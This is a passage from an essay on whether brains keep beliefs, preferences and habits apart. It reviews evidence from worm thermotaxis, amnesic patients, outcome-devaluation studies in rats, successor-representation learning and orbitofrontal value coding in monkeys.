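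They found a second mechanism where AFD passes its signal to a neuron called AIY. Warming produced a response in AIY in 68 per cent of the worms whose training should have sent them towards the warmth, but in only 36 per cent of those whose training should have sent them towards the cold. If the connection transmits the warming signal, the worm keeps going towards the warmth, and if it blocks the signal, the worm can turn back towards the cold.

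The experimenters then used a mammalian protein to add an artificial electrical connection between the two neurons. Worms whose training should have sent them towards the cold now went towards the warmth, although AFD detected temperature as before. The experimenters had identified and changed the part that sets the direction of the preference. Cho's *Parallel encoding of sensory history and behavioral preference* describes a similar arrangement for smells.

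This is evidence against Goetz's second corollary, because something like a belief ("it is getting warmer") and something like a preference ("warmer is better") depend on different mechanisms, even though both are in a single cell. The evidence against his main claim is weaker, because the gate could equally be a step in a procedure, such as "if it is getting warmer, keep going". The experiment also doesn't show where the worm stores its remembered temperature. A worm that wants 15 degrees must seek cooler places when it is at 20 and warmer places when it is at 10, so something has to compare the remembered temperature with the present one and set the gate. The experimenters overrode the gate but didn't change the remembered temperature.

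### Representations that describe and direct at once

Ruth Millikan would say that a single state often does the jobs of both a belief and a preference. In 1995 she called such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle books with a head at each end. One of her examples is the call a hen makes when she finds food. She is telling her chicks both that there is food here and to come and eat it. The call can go wrong because there is no food or because the chicks don't come.

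In Millikan's account, the call leads the chick straight to the action, without the chick having to put together a statement and an order. Nor does the chick have to reason from a belief and a desire, as Sydney did before she walked to the fridge. Millikan therefore thought that pushmi-pullyu representations were more primitive than separate beliefs and desires.

She can say that the fly's weakened connections both describe the smell as dangerous and direct the fly to leave, and that this is a fact about what the connections are for. Goetz, by contrast, says there is no fact about whether the moth has a belief, a preference or a motor program.

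Philosophers who study signalling games can measure how far a signal leans towards describing the world or directing an act. In these games, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver responds with an act. David Lewis, who introduced the games in 1969, used the story of Paul Revere as an example. A man in a church tower hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Revere gives the matching warning. One lantern could mean "they are coming by land" or "warn people about the land route", and the signal works equally well under either reading.

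Brian Skyrms later measured how much a signal *m* changes the probabilities of the states and of the acts. Its information about the states, in bits, is the sum over all states *s* of

P(*s* | *m*) × log₂ [P(*s* | *m*) / P(*s*)],

where P(*s*) is the probability of the state before the signal and P(*s* | *m*) its probability afterwards. The information about the acts has the same formula, with acts in place of states. If land and sea are equally likely and nobody makes mistakes, one lantern raises the probability of a land attack from ½ to 1, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. It also raises the probability that Revere warns about the land route from ½ to 1, which is 1 bit again.

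| Case (states equally likely) | Bits about states | Bits about acts |
|---|---|---|
| Two routes, two warnings | 1 | 1 |
| Four routes, each with its own signal, but only two warnings | 2 | 1 |
| Two routes, but the sender picks between two warnings for each | 1 | 2 |
| Two routes, two warnings, sender wrong one time in ten | 0.53 | 1 |

The signal in the second row is more descriptive than directive, and the one in the third is more directive than descriptive. The last row shows a weakness in the measure, which makes a sender with poor eyesight appear to be giving orders even though he and Revere use the lanterns exactly as in the first row.

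The measure also depends on which situations we include. Take an idealised worm whose AFD neuron always detects warming and whose gate always works. If its training sends it towards the warmth, AFD's signal carries one bit about the temperature and one bit about whether the worm carries on, so it looks like a pushmi-pullyu. Now include an equal number of worms whose training sends them towards the cold. The signal still carries one bit about the temperature but none about whether the worm carries on, because half the worms carry on and half turn back. The second calculation is more informative about the worm's organisation, since a few hours of training can move a worm from one group to the other. Nobody has found training that makes the moth turn its belly to the light.

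### Do these animals have beliefs or preferences at all?

A defender of separate beliefs and preferences can accept all these results and reply that simple animals have neither. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, describes how the philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguishes simple detection from belief-like states. When a puff of air moves the hairs on a cockroach, it runs. Sterelny calls this a detection system, because one cue triggers one response. He thinks a state is belief-like only if it lasts, combines several sources of information, and can be used in more than one kind of behaviour.

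By this standard, the moth's response to light and the rat's bent leg are not beliefs. The fly's memory of the shock probably isn't one either, and even the ant's home vector is doubtful if all it does is guide the ant home. If the reply is right, Goetz's examples can't support a claim about all brains, because an animal without beliefs has none to separate from its algorithms, and we can't learn from it whether animals with beliefs separate theirs.

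Goetz could answer that larger brains evolved from circuits like these, with no sharp step at which beliefs appeared. That is probably true, but gradual change can still produce a large difference. The thermostat and the kettle would differ just as much if engineers had turned one into the other through a thousand small modifications.

Spurrett thinks that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. He points to computer programs that learn by trial and error which action works best in each situation, without storing how one situation leads to another. Such a program ranks its actions, so it has preferences in his sense, but it has no model of the world. He cautions that programmers often give these programs a clear description of each situation, which a real animal would have to work out for itself.

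Spurrett defines preferences as rankings of actions. On his account, the fly's weakened connections are part of a preference because they rank leaving above approaching when the smell is present. By contrast, an animal that ranks outcomes, such as being shocked or not, can change its behaviour when an outcome becomes better or worse for it. An experimenter could test whether the fly does this by making shocks harmless to it after it had learned about the smell. If the fly then approached the smell at the first opportunity, its memory would have been about the shock. If it stopped leaving only after meeting the smell several more times, the connections would have held only a ranking of actions.

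## Whether mammalian brains keep facts apart from habits

Since 1981, psychologists have tested rats by teaching them to work for a food, making the food unpleasant, and seeing whether they keep working. The results suggest that a mammal can act either on a fact about the food or out of habit. Researchers already had reason to think that facts and habits depend on different parts of the brain, because some patients who could no longer learn facts could still learn skills.

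### Learning without remembering

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from H.M., a man with severe epilepsy. The operation destroyed much of his hippocampus, a structure deep inside each lobe, and afterwards he forgot events soon after they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although the task seemed new to him each day. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) reported that he could also learn very simple mazes, but slowly, and only if they had few enough turns to fit into his immediate memory. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues later tested 28 amnesic patients on keeping a pointer on a target on a rotating disc, and all of them learned normally.

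In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found the same pattern in a task that depends less on movement. They taught amnesic patients to read words in mirror writing. The patients got faster at the normal rate and were still fast three months later, but they were poor at recognising the words they had read. Cohen and Squire borrowed Gilbert Ryle's distinction between "knowing how" and "knowing that", and proposed that the brain handles the two separately.

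These results could also come from a single memory system in which facts are more fragile than skills, so that any damage would affect facts first. To rule this out, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which one group of patients loses the first ability and keeps the second, while another group does the opposite.

Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Squire reported one in 1996, using a game of predicting the weather. On each trial a player sees up to three of four cards, in one of 14 combinations, and guesses sun or rain. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes a version in which one card goes with rain 75 per cent of the time, another goes with sun 75 per cent of the time, and the other two favour one outcome by only 57 to 43. Remembering a single trial therefore helps little. A player who sees one of the weaker cards and guesses whatever happened the last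 time it appeared will be right about 51 per cent of the time (0.57² + 0.43²).

In an earlier study, *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck found that amnesic patients improved from 50 per cent correct to about 65 per cent, at the same rate as healthy people. The 1996 experiment added patients with Parkinson's disease, which deprives the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, of dopamine. Over the first 50 trials the amnesic patients again learned normally, but the Parkinson's patients did not. When asked about the session afterwards, the Parkinson's patients remembered it as well as healthy people did, while the amnesic patients remembered very little.

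This is better evidence that brains keep facts apart from habits than H.M.'s star tracing, because guessing the weather isn't a motor skill. A healthy person could know as a fact that a certain card usually means rain. The amnesic patients gave answers that fitted this fact, but they couldn't recall it.

*Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness* (Bayley, Frascino and Squire, 2005) describes two severely amnesic patients who learned, over many weeks, which object to choose in each of eight pairs. When the experimenters then put all the objects together, the patients couldn't sort the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Like the reflex animal that spits out yew but can't use it to poison a rat, they could use what they had learned only in the original task.

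### Doubts about the two systems

People can also learn the weather game by watching, where they see the cards and the weather together instead of guessing and then finding out whether they were right. Shohamy and her colleagues (2004) found that Parkinson's patients did worse than healthy people when they had to guess, but not when they watched. The relation between cards and weather was the same in both versions, so the striatum may matter for learning from the success or failure of one's own guesses, whatever is being learned.

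Healthy people can apparently learn the game either way. In 2006 Karin Foerde, Knowlton and Russell Poldrack had people learn it while counting tones. The distraction made little difference to their predictions, but it left them less able to answer other questions about the cards. *Asking the right questions* points out a gap in the argument from patients. The fact that people without a working hippocampus can play the game doesn't show that people with one play it the same way. The argument also assumes that the two systems don't normally interact.

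Katharina Henke proposed a different classification in 2010. She pointed to evidence that the hippocampus supports some unconscious learning, and argued that researchers should distinguish memory systems by how they process information. In her model, one system quickly forms flexible associations, such as who said what at a party. Another slowly forms rigid associations, and a third quickly registers single items, as when a face looks familiar. General knowledge belongs with habits in the slow system, because people can build it by repetition. If Henke is right, the main division between memory systems doesn't separate facts from procedures. But her distinction between flexible and rigid associations still matters to Goetz's claim, because a flexible association is one that several processes can use.

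Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, object that H.M. never acquired a skill, because someone told him what to do each day and he used those instructions while he traced the star. Shumita Roy and Norman Park later found that amnesic patients got better at handling unfamiliar tools from day to day, but only if the experimenters explained the tools again every day. We wouldn't call a tennis player skilled if she needed a daily reminder of what a racket is. Stanley and Krakauer call what the patients retained "motor acuity", meaning smoother and less variable movement, which they compare to sharper perception and don't count as knowledge. On their view, a skill also requires a growing knowledge of facts about which action to choose.

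The case of an amnesic artist known as L.S.J. gives them some support. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* reports that she had lost much of her factual knowledge, including who had created famous works of art, but had kept facts related to her own skills in painting, music, flying and driving.

Stanley and Krakauer weaken the evidence from mirror drawing more than the evidence from the weather game or the eight pairs, because in those two tasks the patients learned which answer to give rather than how to move. They also distinguish knowledge from acuity. Their argument challenges the idea that a skill consists wholly of one or the other, but not the distinction itself.

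### The rat and the spoiled food

These patients' memories reveal little about what they wanted. Psychologists can study wants better through outcome devaluation, which means making a rat's food unpleasant.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter lets it eat some pellets away from the lever and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. A rat that knows pressing produces those pellets, and no longer wants them, should press less, while a rat that presses merely because the lever is there should keep pressing. The experimenter delivers no pellets during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn then that pressing leads to something unpleasant.

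Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran this experiment in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind free. Some rats then became sick after eating the earned pellets, and others after eating the free ones. The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than the others. Sickness alone can't explain the difference, since both groups had been sick. The rats had combined a fact about the lever with a new dislike, much as Sven combined his wish to see New Zealand with a belief about visas.

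In 1992 Bernard Balleine found that rats also have to learn what a food is worth to them. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and tested them when they were full. They pressed less only if they had already eaten that food while full. So a rat's estimate of a food's value can be out of date even when its knowledge of the lever is correct. This is evidence against Goetz's second corollary, because the experimenter can change what the rat wants without changing what it expects from the lever.

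How much a rat has practiced affects whether it keeps pressing a lever for food that has made it sick. In 1982 Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less for such food, while rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good.

The rats don't lose the fact when they acquire the habit. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex, a small area at the front of the brain, in rats that had practised for a long time, and the rats went back to pressing less for the spoiled food. In the striatum, damage to the inner part makes rats ignore devaluation even after little practice, while damage to the outer part keeps them sensitive to it even after a lot. In this one kind of task, then, experimenters can remove the habit and leave the fact in use, or the reverse.

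### How practice turns facts into procedures

John Anderson, who devised the mimicry argument, also developed a theory of skill called ACT, and later ACT-R. *Health Information Literacy and Competencies of Information Age Students* outlines its three stages. A learner first gathers facts, then compiles them into a procedure, and finally works from that procedure. Someone who phones Ann for the first time has a general rule, "to phone a person, recall her number and dial it", and a fact, "Ann's number is 555 0142". With practice, the caller acquires a new rule, "to phone Ann, dial 555 0142", and no longer needs to look up the fact. Anderson called this proceduralization, and used the term "composition" for the merging of several rules that always follow one another.

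Here the brain is doing partial evaluation, and the drawback is the same. If Ann changes her number, her friend may know the new one and still dial the old one.

But the compiled rule still begins with the goal "to phone Ann", so if the friend quarrels with Ann and no longer wants to speak to her, she won't use it. Her procedure has a fact built into it, but it still depends on a separate preference. The rat that presses for spoiled food is no longer guided by its preference. Both behaviors are habits in the everyday sense, but only the rat's would fail the devaluation test.

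Experimenters have found it surprisingly hard to produce in people the kind of habit seen in rats. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were full. People who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than people who had trained for one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to make people more habitual by training them longer. Two were attempts to repeat the snack experiment. In another, 74 students learned, over either 6 or 99 trials, to press foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shocks and told the students. Those with more training did not press the useless pedal any more than those with less.

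Ninety-nine trials may be too few to produce a habit, and a student who has just heard that a wrist is safe has good reason to think about what she is doing. More recent attempts to produce habits in people have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game, played on people's own phones, in which longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. Those who engaged with it most were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a session of about an hour, but whether this corresponds to habits in daily life has yet to be checked.

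Someone may also fail the devaluation test either because she has a strong habit or because she is bad at using what she knows. De Wit and colleagues think the second may fit people with compulsive disorders better. The strength of the devaluation matters as well. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue prompts people to work for a reward. Letting people eat their fill of the reward made little difference to the cue's effect, but making the reward completely worthless disrupted that effect. Responses that look automatic may therefore still depend on how much someone stands to lose.

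### Two ways to work out what to do

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between two ways of learning from rewards. A model-free learner stores an estimate of the long-run value of each action or situation and adjusts it after each reward, but keeps no record of why an estimate is high. Spurrett's programs that rank actions by trial and error are model-free. A model-based learner stores which situation follows which and how rewarding each one is, and uses this to work out the best action when it has to choose. Many neuroscientists have identified model-free learning with habit and model-based learning with the use of facts.

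There is also an arrangement between the two, the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. The learner stores how often it expects to visit each later situation, and separately stores how rewarding each situation is. The value of a situation s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), adding over every situation s′.

Here R(s′) is the reward in s′, and M(s, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the learner expects after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. Each further step multiplies a visit's weight by a discount γ between 0 and 1. *Reward Bases* derives M by adding up routes of every length:

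M = I + γT + γ²T² + …,

where T holds the probabilities of single steps and I counts the situation the learner is already in.

Suppose a rat always runs from a start room through a middle room to an end room, where the trial finishes. The start room is empty, the middle room has 2 pellets and the end room has 10. With γ = 0.9, the expected visits from the start room are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so

V(start) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.9.

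The experimenter removes the food from the end room and puts the rat directly in that room, where it finds the food gone. The rat lowers its reward estimate for the end room, R(end), from 10 to 0. The value of the start room immediately falls to 1.8, although the rat hasn't been back there.

Now suppose she leaves the food where it was but locks the door between the middle room and the end room. She puts the rat in the middle room, where it discovers the locked door and the trial ends. The start room is again worth 1.8. The rat updates the visits it expects from the middle room, but its record for the start room still contains 0.81 visits to the end room, so it still values the start room at 9.9. The rat has to run from the start room again to correct this value. If each run halves the error, the value falls to 5.85 after one run.

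| What the rat stores | V(start) after the food has gone | V(start) after the door is locked |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free: the value of each room | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Successor representation: expected visits and rewards | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| Model-based: single steps and rewards | 1.8 | 1.8 |

This intermediate arrangement is a compromise between speed and flexibility. *Predictive representations* (2024) makes the general point that stored answers to certain questions take little computation to use, but only those questions get accurate answers.

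### Neither a fact nor a habit

The expected visits are like beliefs in that they can be wrong, but they are only partly about the world. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines M relative to the animal's policy, so a rat's record of where it will go depends partly on the layout of the rooms and partly on what it usually does there.

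Suppose the start room has a second door, to a room that has always been empty. The rat never goes in, so it expects no visits. The experimenter then carries it into that room and lets it find 100 pellets. The value of the start room doesn't change, because 0 expected visits × 100 pellets is 0. R now includes the rat's new interest in the second room, but M still reflects a choice the rat made when the room was empty. Someone who read R would learn what the rat wants now but would wrongly predict its next run. This is close to Goetz's first corollary, except that the preference in M is an old one.

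Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people learn in this way. In the first experiment, 58 people played twenty games in which sequences of pictures led to rewards. They learned which starting picture led to the larger reward, and then saw only the later parts of the sequences. In some games the two final rewards had been swapped, and in others the routes to them had been swapped. Either change meant that the other starting picture now led to the larger reward.

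A purely model-free learner would keep its preferences about the starting pictures whether the rewards or the routes changed. A model-based learner would revise them equally in both cases, and a learner that used only the successor representation would revise them only when the rewards changed. People revised their preferences in both cases, but more after a change in rewards, and they took longer to answer after a change in routes. Momennejad and colleagues explained this as a mixture of stored predictions and fresh calculation.

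People might instead calculate everything afresh but learn about rewards faster than about routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner, which corrects 90 per cent of an error about rewards at each step and 30 per cent of an error about routes. The second 2017 experiment helps to rule out this explanation. In one condition, like the second door, only the rewards changed, but the change made a previously inferior path the best one. Someone who learned quickly about rewards should have adapted well, but people had difficulty with this condition too, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*.

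How people learn such predictions is less clear. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) note that researchers had mostly assumed one learning rule without testing it, and they use people's reaction times to compare that rule with others.

### Habits that contain no values

In "Habits without values" (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig rejected the identification of habits with model-free learning. A model-free learner repeats an action because it has stored a high value for it. Miller and his colleagues proposed that an animal forms a habit just by repeating an action, whatever the result. In their model the strength H of a habit moves a small fraction α of the way towards 1 each time the animal performs the action, so after n uninterrupted repetitions, starting from zero,

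H = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 0.01, ten repetitions give a strength of about 0.10 and 300 give about 0.95. The formula has no reward term, so rewards affect the strength only by leading the animal to repeat the action.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. People who had made a choice more often later showed a stronger habit, and this effect was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. An exploratory analysis of the phone game gave similar evidence. People who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed, whereas the older theory predicts they would be more habitual.

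If Miller and his colleagues are right, a habit of this kind isn't a preference, because it doesn't rank anything above anything else, although it pushes the animal towards an action as a preference would. A rat that presses a lever for food it now dislikes would have one preference and a habit that conflicts with it, rather than two preferences. The brain would then separate preferences from procedures more clearly than it does in the model-free account. But the two would be harder to tell apart from the animal's behaviour, because most habits begin as things the animal wanted to do.

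### What would establish a clean division

If a rat's brain stores facts, preferences and habits separately, an experimenter who could find each one should be able to change it without changing the others. Changing the rat's record that a certain lever produces pellets should change how it acts wherever that fact matters, whether it wants pellets or wants to avoid them, but not how much it likes them. Reducing its liking for pellets should make it work less for them at a lever, on a chain and in a maze, but it should still expect to find them in the same places. Removing a habit should leave both the record and the liking unchanged.

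Silencing the infralimbic cortex comes close to the last of these. Making a food unpleasant changes how much a rat likes it, but through the rat's experience rather than by directly changing an identified part of its brain. Nobody has done all three in one animal. The attempt might fail in an animal that uses a successor representation. Such an animal predicts the future from its own usual behaviour, so an experimenter couldn't change its predictions and its past preferences independently.

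## Whether brains have a separate store of values

Making a food unpleasant changes how much a rat wants it but not what the rat knows about the lever. That separates wanting from expecting in the rat's behaviour, but it doesn't tell us whether the rat's brain stores wants separately. The answer depends on which wants we mean. Innate drives, such as thirst, develop without learning. Learned values come from experience, as when a dog gets excited by the sound of a tin opener. Considered preferences are the ones people stand by when they think about them. A smoker who has decided to quit has a considered preference against the cigarette she craves.

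### Desire as a link to the reward system

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder pointed out that desires move people to act, make it pleasant to get what they want, and determine what their brains treat as a reward when they learn. He argued that only the role in learning is essential to desire, and that action and pleasure are common effects.

The brain's reward signal is usually thought to come from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. As Spurrett explains, recordings published in 1997 suggested that these neurons signal a prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. If a monkey gets a drop of juice when it expected none, the error is 1 − 0 = 1. Once a light reliably comes before the juice, the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. The neurons then respond to the light instead, because the monkey can't predict the light.

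On Schroeder's theory, a mother wants her daughter to be safe if her brain uses its representation of the daughter's safety as a reward in this kind of learning. Her belief that the daughter is safe can use the same representation, but the desire depends on how that representation connects to the reward system. So an investigator who found a sentence in someone's head, and couldn't tell whether it was a belief or a desire, would know to look at its connections to the reward system.

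She wouldn't find all the desires in one place, though, because such connections could start almost anywhere in the cortex. The dopamine signal also mixes desire with belief. A large burst could mean that the monkey values the juice highly or that it hadn't expected any.

Critics object that a creature could want things without being able to learn from rewards. A man who lost that ability in an accident would presumably still want a drink of water. Schroeder can answer that he is describing what desires turn out to be rather than what the word "desire" means, just as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. His theory also covers only what people want for its own sake, so it doesn't apply directly to Sven's desire for a visa.

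### Why an animal might need a scale of values

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argued that evolution should often favour brains that represent how much different actions or outcomes are worth. Animals have to choose between activities because they use the same body parts for many of them. For example, an animal uses the same legs to reach a waterhole and to run from the lion beside it. The benefits and drawbacks of each action also come in different kinds, such as energy, time, risk and water, so the animal needs some way to weigh them against one another.

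A single scale of value requires less storage and updating than separate rules for each pair of actions. An animal that chose among 20 actions by comparing them in pairs would need 190 rules (20 × 19 ÷ 2). With a single scale, it would need 20 ratings, and when it got thirsty, it could raise the rating for drinking instead of changing 19 rules.

This argument is about what would be useful, and Spurrett accepts that no real organism has a complete and consistent set of ratings. An animal might rate its foods in great detail but switch between feeding and resting by some other mechanism. He also distinguishes these ratings from desires, because a rating needn't be conscious or play any part in deliberation. Even if all mammals have such ratings, they may not be what people mean by their values.

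### The steering part of the brain

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, places innate drives in a "steering subsystem" of evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A separate "learning subsystem" does large-scale learning in areas such as the cortex. It makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and starts with no useful content, so it has to learn all of it. The steering subsystem sends it reward signals, for example when a hungry animal eats. Byrnes thinks that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these signals.

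One of his arguments concerns a mouse that runs when a dark shape, possibly a hawk, grows larger overhead. The genome can't connect the visual cortex's hawk neurons to the running circuit, because the cortex learns its categories from experience and the neurons that come to represent hawks could be anywhere in it. The mouse therefore needs a second, innate visual system, which it has in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus.

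*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, offers cellular evidence for this division. Recent atlases of the mouse brain sort neurons into types by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most types. Chen and Macosko think the learning part grows by repeating similar circuits, while the steering part grows by adding specialised ones.

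The variety of cells doesn't establish that the steering part contains values. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, in which dozens of muscles have to contract in the right order without letting food into the airway. That requires specialised circuits whether or not any of them sends a reward signal. Their better evidence comes from experiments on rodents, in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch or nausea.

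If Byrnes is right, brains separate innate drives from learned knowledge, but the drives are procedures. He compares the steering part to tax software, which has separate code for each special case. The hypothalamus only needs a circuit that responds when a hungry animal eats, not a stored proposition that eating when hungry is good. Goetz's first corollary, that some preferences may lie in the algorithms, would then be true of innate drives, even though anatomists could locate them.

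### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In 2013 the psychologists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested whether a new bodily need can change the value of a cue before the animal has learned anything more about it. Whenever one lever slid out of the wall, they squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into a rat's mouth. After a different lever appeared, they squirted in a sugar solution. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and to back away from the salt lever.

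The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats ran to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, much as they did with the sugar lever. They did this even though they had always found the salt disgusting and hadn't tasted it since their bodies began to need it.

If the rats had stored only a bad value for the lever, they would have kept away until they tasted the salt again. They seem to have combined a memory of what followed the lever with a new appetite:

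value of the lever = (how strongly it predicts salt) × (what salt is worth now).

If the rat fully expects salt, the first number is 1. When the worth of salt rises from −1 to +1, the lever's value does too, although the rat has learned nothing new about the lever.

This is strong evidence that a drive can change while a fact stays the same. The result differs from Balleine's, whose rats pressed less for food when full only if they had already eaten that food while full. Salt may be a special case, because a shortage of sodium releases hormones that act on innate circuits. The tasks also differed, because Balleine's rats had to press a lever to get food, while Robinson and Berridge's rats got nothing for approaching their lever.

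### Changing how a mouse feels about a place

In 2014, Roger Redondo, Susumu Tonegawa and their colleagues came closer to changing a learned value directly when they reversed the emotional effect of a memory stored in the hippocampus of male mice.

1. They made the hippocampal neurons that were active during an experience sensitive to light. For some mice the experience was a series of shocks in a chamber, and for others it was time with a female.
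2. They shone light on those neurons whenever a mouse entered one part of a different box. Mice with the shock memory avoided that part, and mice with the pleasant memory stayed there longer.
3. They reactivated the shock memory while a mouse was with a female, or the pleasant memory while a mouse received shocks.
4. When they repeated the test in the box, the light had the opposite effect. Neurons that had made a mouse leave now made it stay, and the reverse.

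The same procedure didn't reverse the effect of neurons in the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and reward. The hippocampal neurons therefore seem to carry neutral information about the place, which the brain can link to either good or bad. In the fly, by contrast, the same weakened connections could count as a belief about a shock or a dislike of a smell.

The experimenters could identify part of the memory and change its value while still triggering it with the same neurons. But they changed the value by giving the mouse a new experience, and they didn't test every other use of the memory. The value also appears to depend on connections between the hippocampus and the amygdala, rather than on a separate store of values.

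### What a drop of juice is worth

The most detailed evidence about values at the moment of choice comes from monkeys. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded neurons in an area just above the eyes while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. In one session, a monkey treated a drop of its preferred juice as worth 4.1 drops of the other.

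Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, whichever juice the monkey took. Others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose. A neuron of this second type would respond about equally when the monkey chose one drop of the better juice or four of the worse one, so its response didn't reflect volume or flavour alone. The responses also didn't depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it.

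In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory passed weak electric currents into the same area to test whether these signals affect choices. The neurons for the two juices lie too close together for a current to excite only one group, so the experimenters made use of the way the neurons adjust to the range of values on offer.

Suppose the value of juice A ranges from 0 to 10 units and the value of juice B from 0 to 4, and both groups of neurons fire between 0 and 20 times a second. If a current adds two spikes a second to each group, A will seem worth 1 unit more and B only 0.4 units more. The monkey should then choose A more often.

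A current of 50 microamps had roughly this effect. Across 96 sessions, the bias tended to favour the juice with the wider range (correlation of at least 0.34). In 33 pairs of sessions, the experimenters changed the ranges without changing the juices or moving the electrode, and the bias usually shifted as predicted. Stronger currents made the monkeys' choices more erratic.

These neurons help cause choices, but they are poor candidates for a permanent store of preferences. A researcher quoted by WashU Medicine says there is "no such thing as a grape juice cell". The neurons that represent the value of grape juice in one choice can represent the value of kiwi punch in another. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that damage to this area leaves basic food preferences intact but makes animals much worse at changing their choices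 after they have eaten their fill of a food.

One explanation is that this area calculates values from preferences stored elsewhere. The electric current would then have changed the calculated values but not the preferences. Jezzini and Padoa-Schioppa (2024) note in *Neuronal Activity in the Gustatory Cortex during Economic Choice* that nobody knows where the brain first computes the value of an offer.

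The orbitofrontal cortex doesn't cleanly separate values from the process that compares them. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reported that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison without changing the values of the offers.

Results from rodents conflict. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats' choices didn't change. They had found the same when they silenced the outer part earlier. Silencing the inner part did disrupt another task known to depend on it, so the method was working. But when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silenced the outer part in mice choosing between juices, the relative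 value of the juices changed erratically. Differences between the species or the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. The striatum, the thalamus and other parts of the frontal cortex also carry value signals, and according to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, interfering with these areas affects decisions too.

### The case against economic values in the brain

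Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not normally use economic values, in the orbitofrontal cortex or anywhere else. They defined an economic value as a number on a scale that applies to every kind of good. They accepted that many neurons respond more strongly to better offers. But a better offer also attracts more attention and makes an animal more ready to act, so a neuron that tracks attention or readiness could appear to track value.

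Hayden and Niv proposed that animals learn policies directly. After a good outcome, an animal becomes more likely to do the same thing in the same situation, without estimating what the outcome was worth. A monkey could follow the rule "take juice A unless there is more than four times as much of B" and choose almost exactly as the monkey in the 2006 experiment did.

A third juice could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a monkey treats one drop of A as worth three of B, and one drop of B as worth two of C. If it uses a single scale, it should treat one drop of A as worth six of C the first time it chooses between them. If it has a separate rule for each pair, it won't yet have a rule for that choice.

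Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe evidence for a single scale of value. Neurons that track the value of apple juice do so the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex are more likely than others to choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, choices that are inconsistent with a single scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which discusses doubts about a common currency, cites a brain-imaging study in which activity near the orbitofrontal cortex tracked how much money people would trade to see attractive faces.

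Hayden and Niv could reply that monkeys in these experiments make thousands of choices between a few juices, and may learn to use a scale they wouldn't use in the wild. The salt experiment is harder to explain by direct policy learning alone, because the rats had learned to back away from the lever and had not yet received any reward for approaching it. But the rats could have recognised salt as something they needed without comparing it with food, water and everything else, so the experiment doesn't establish a common scale.

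### Wanting without liking

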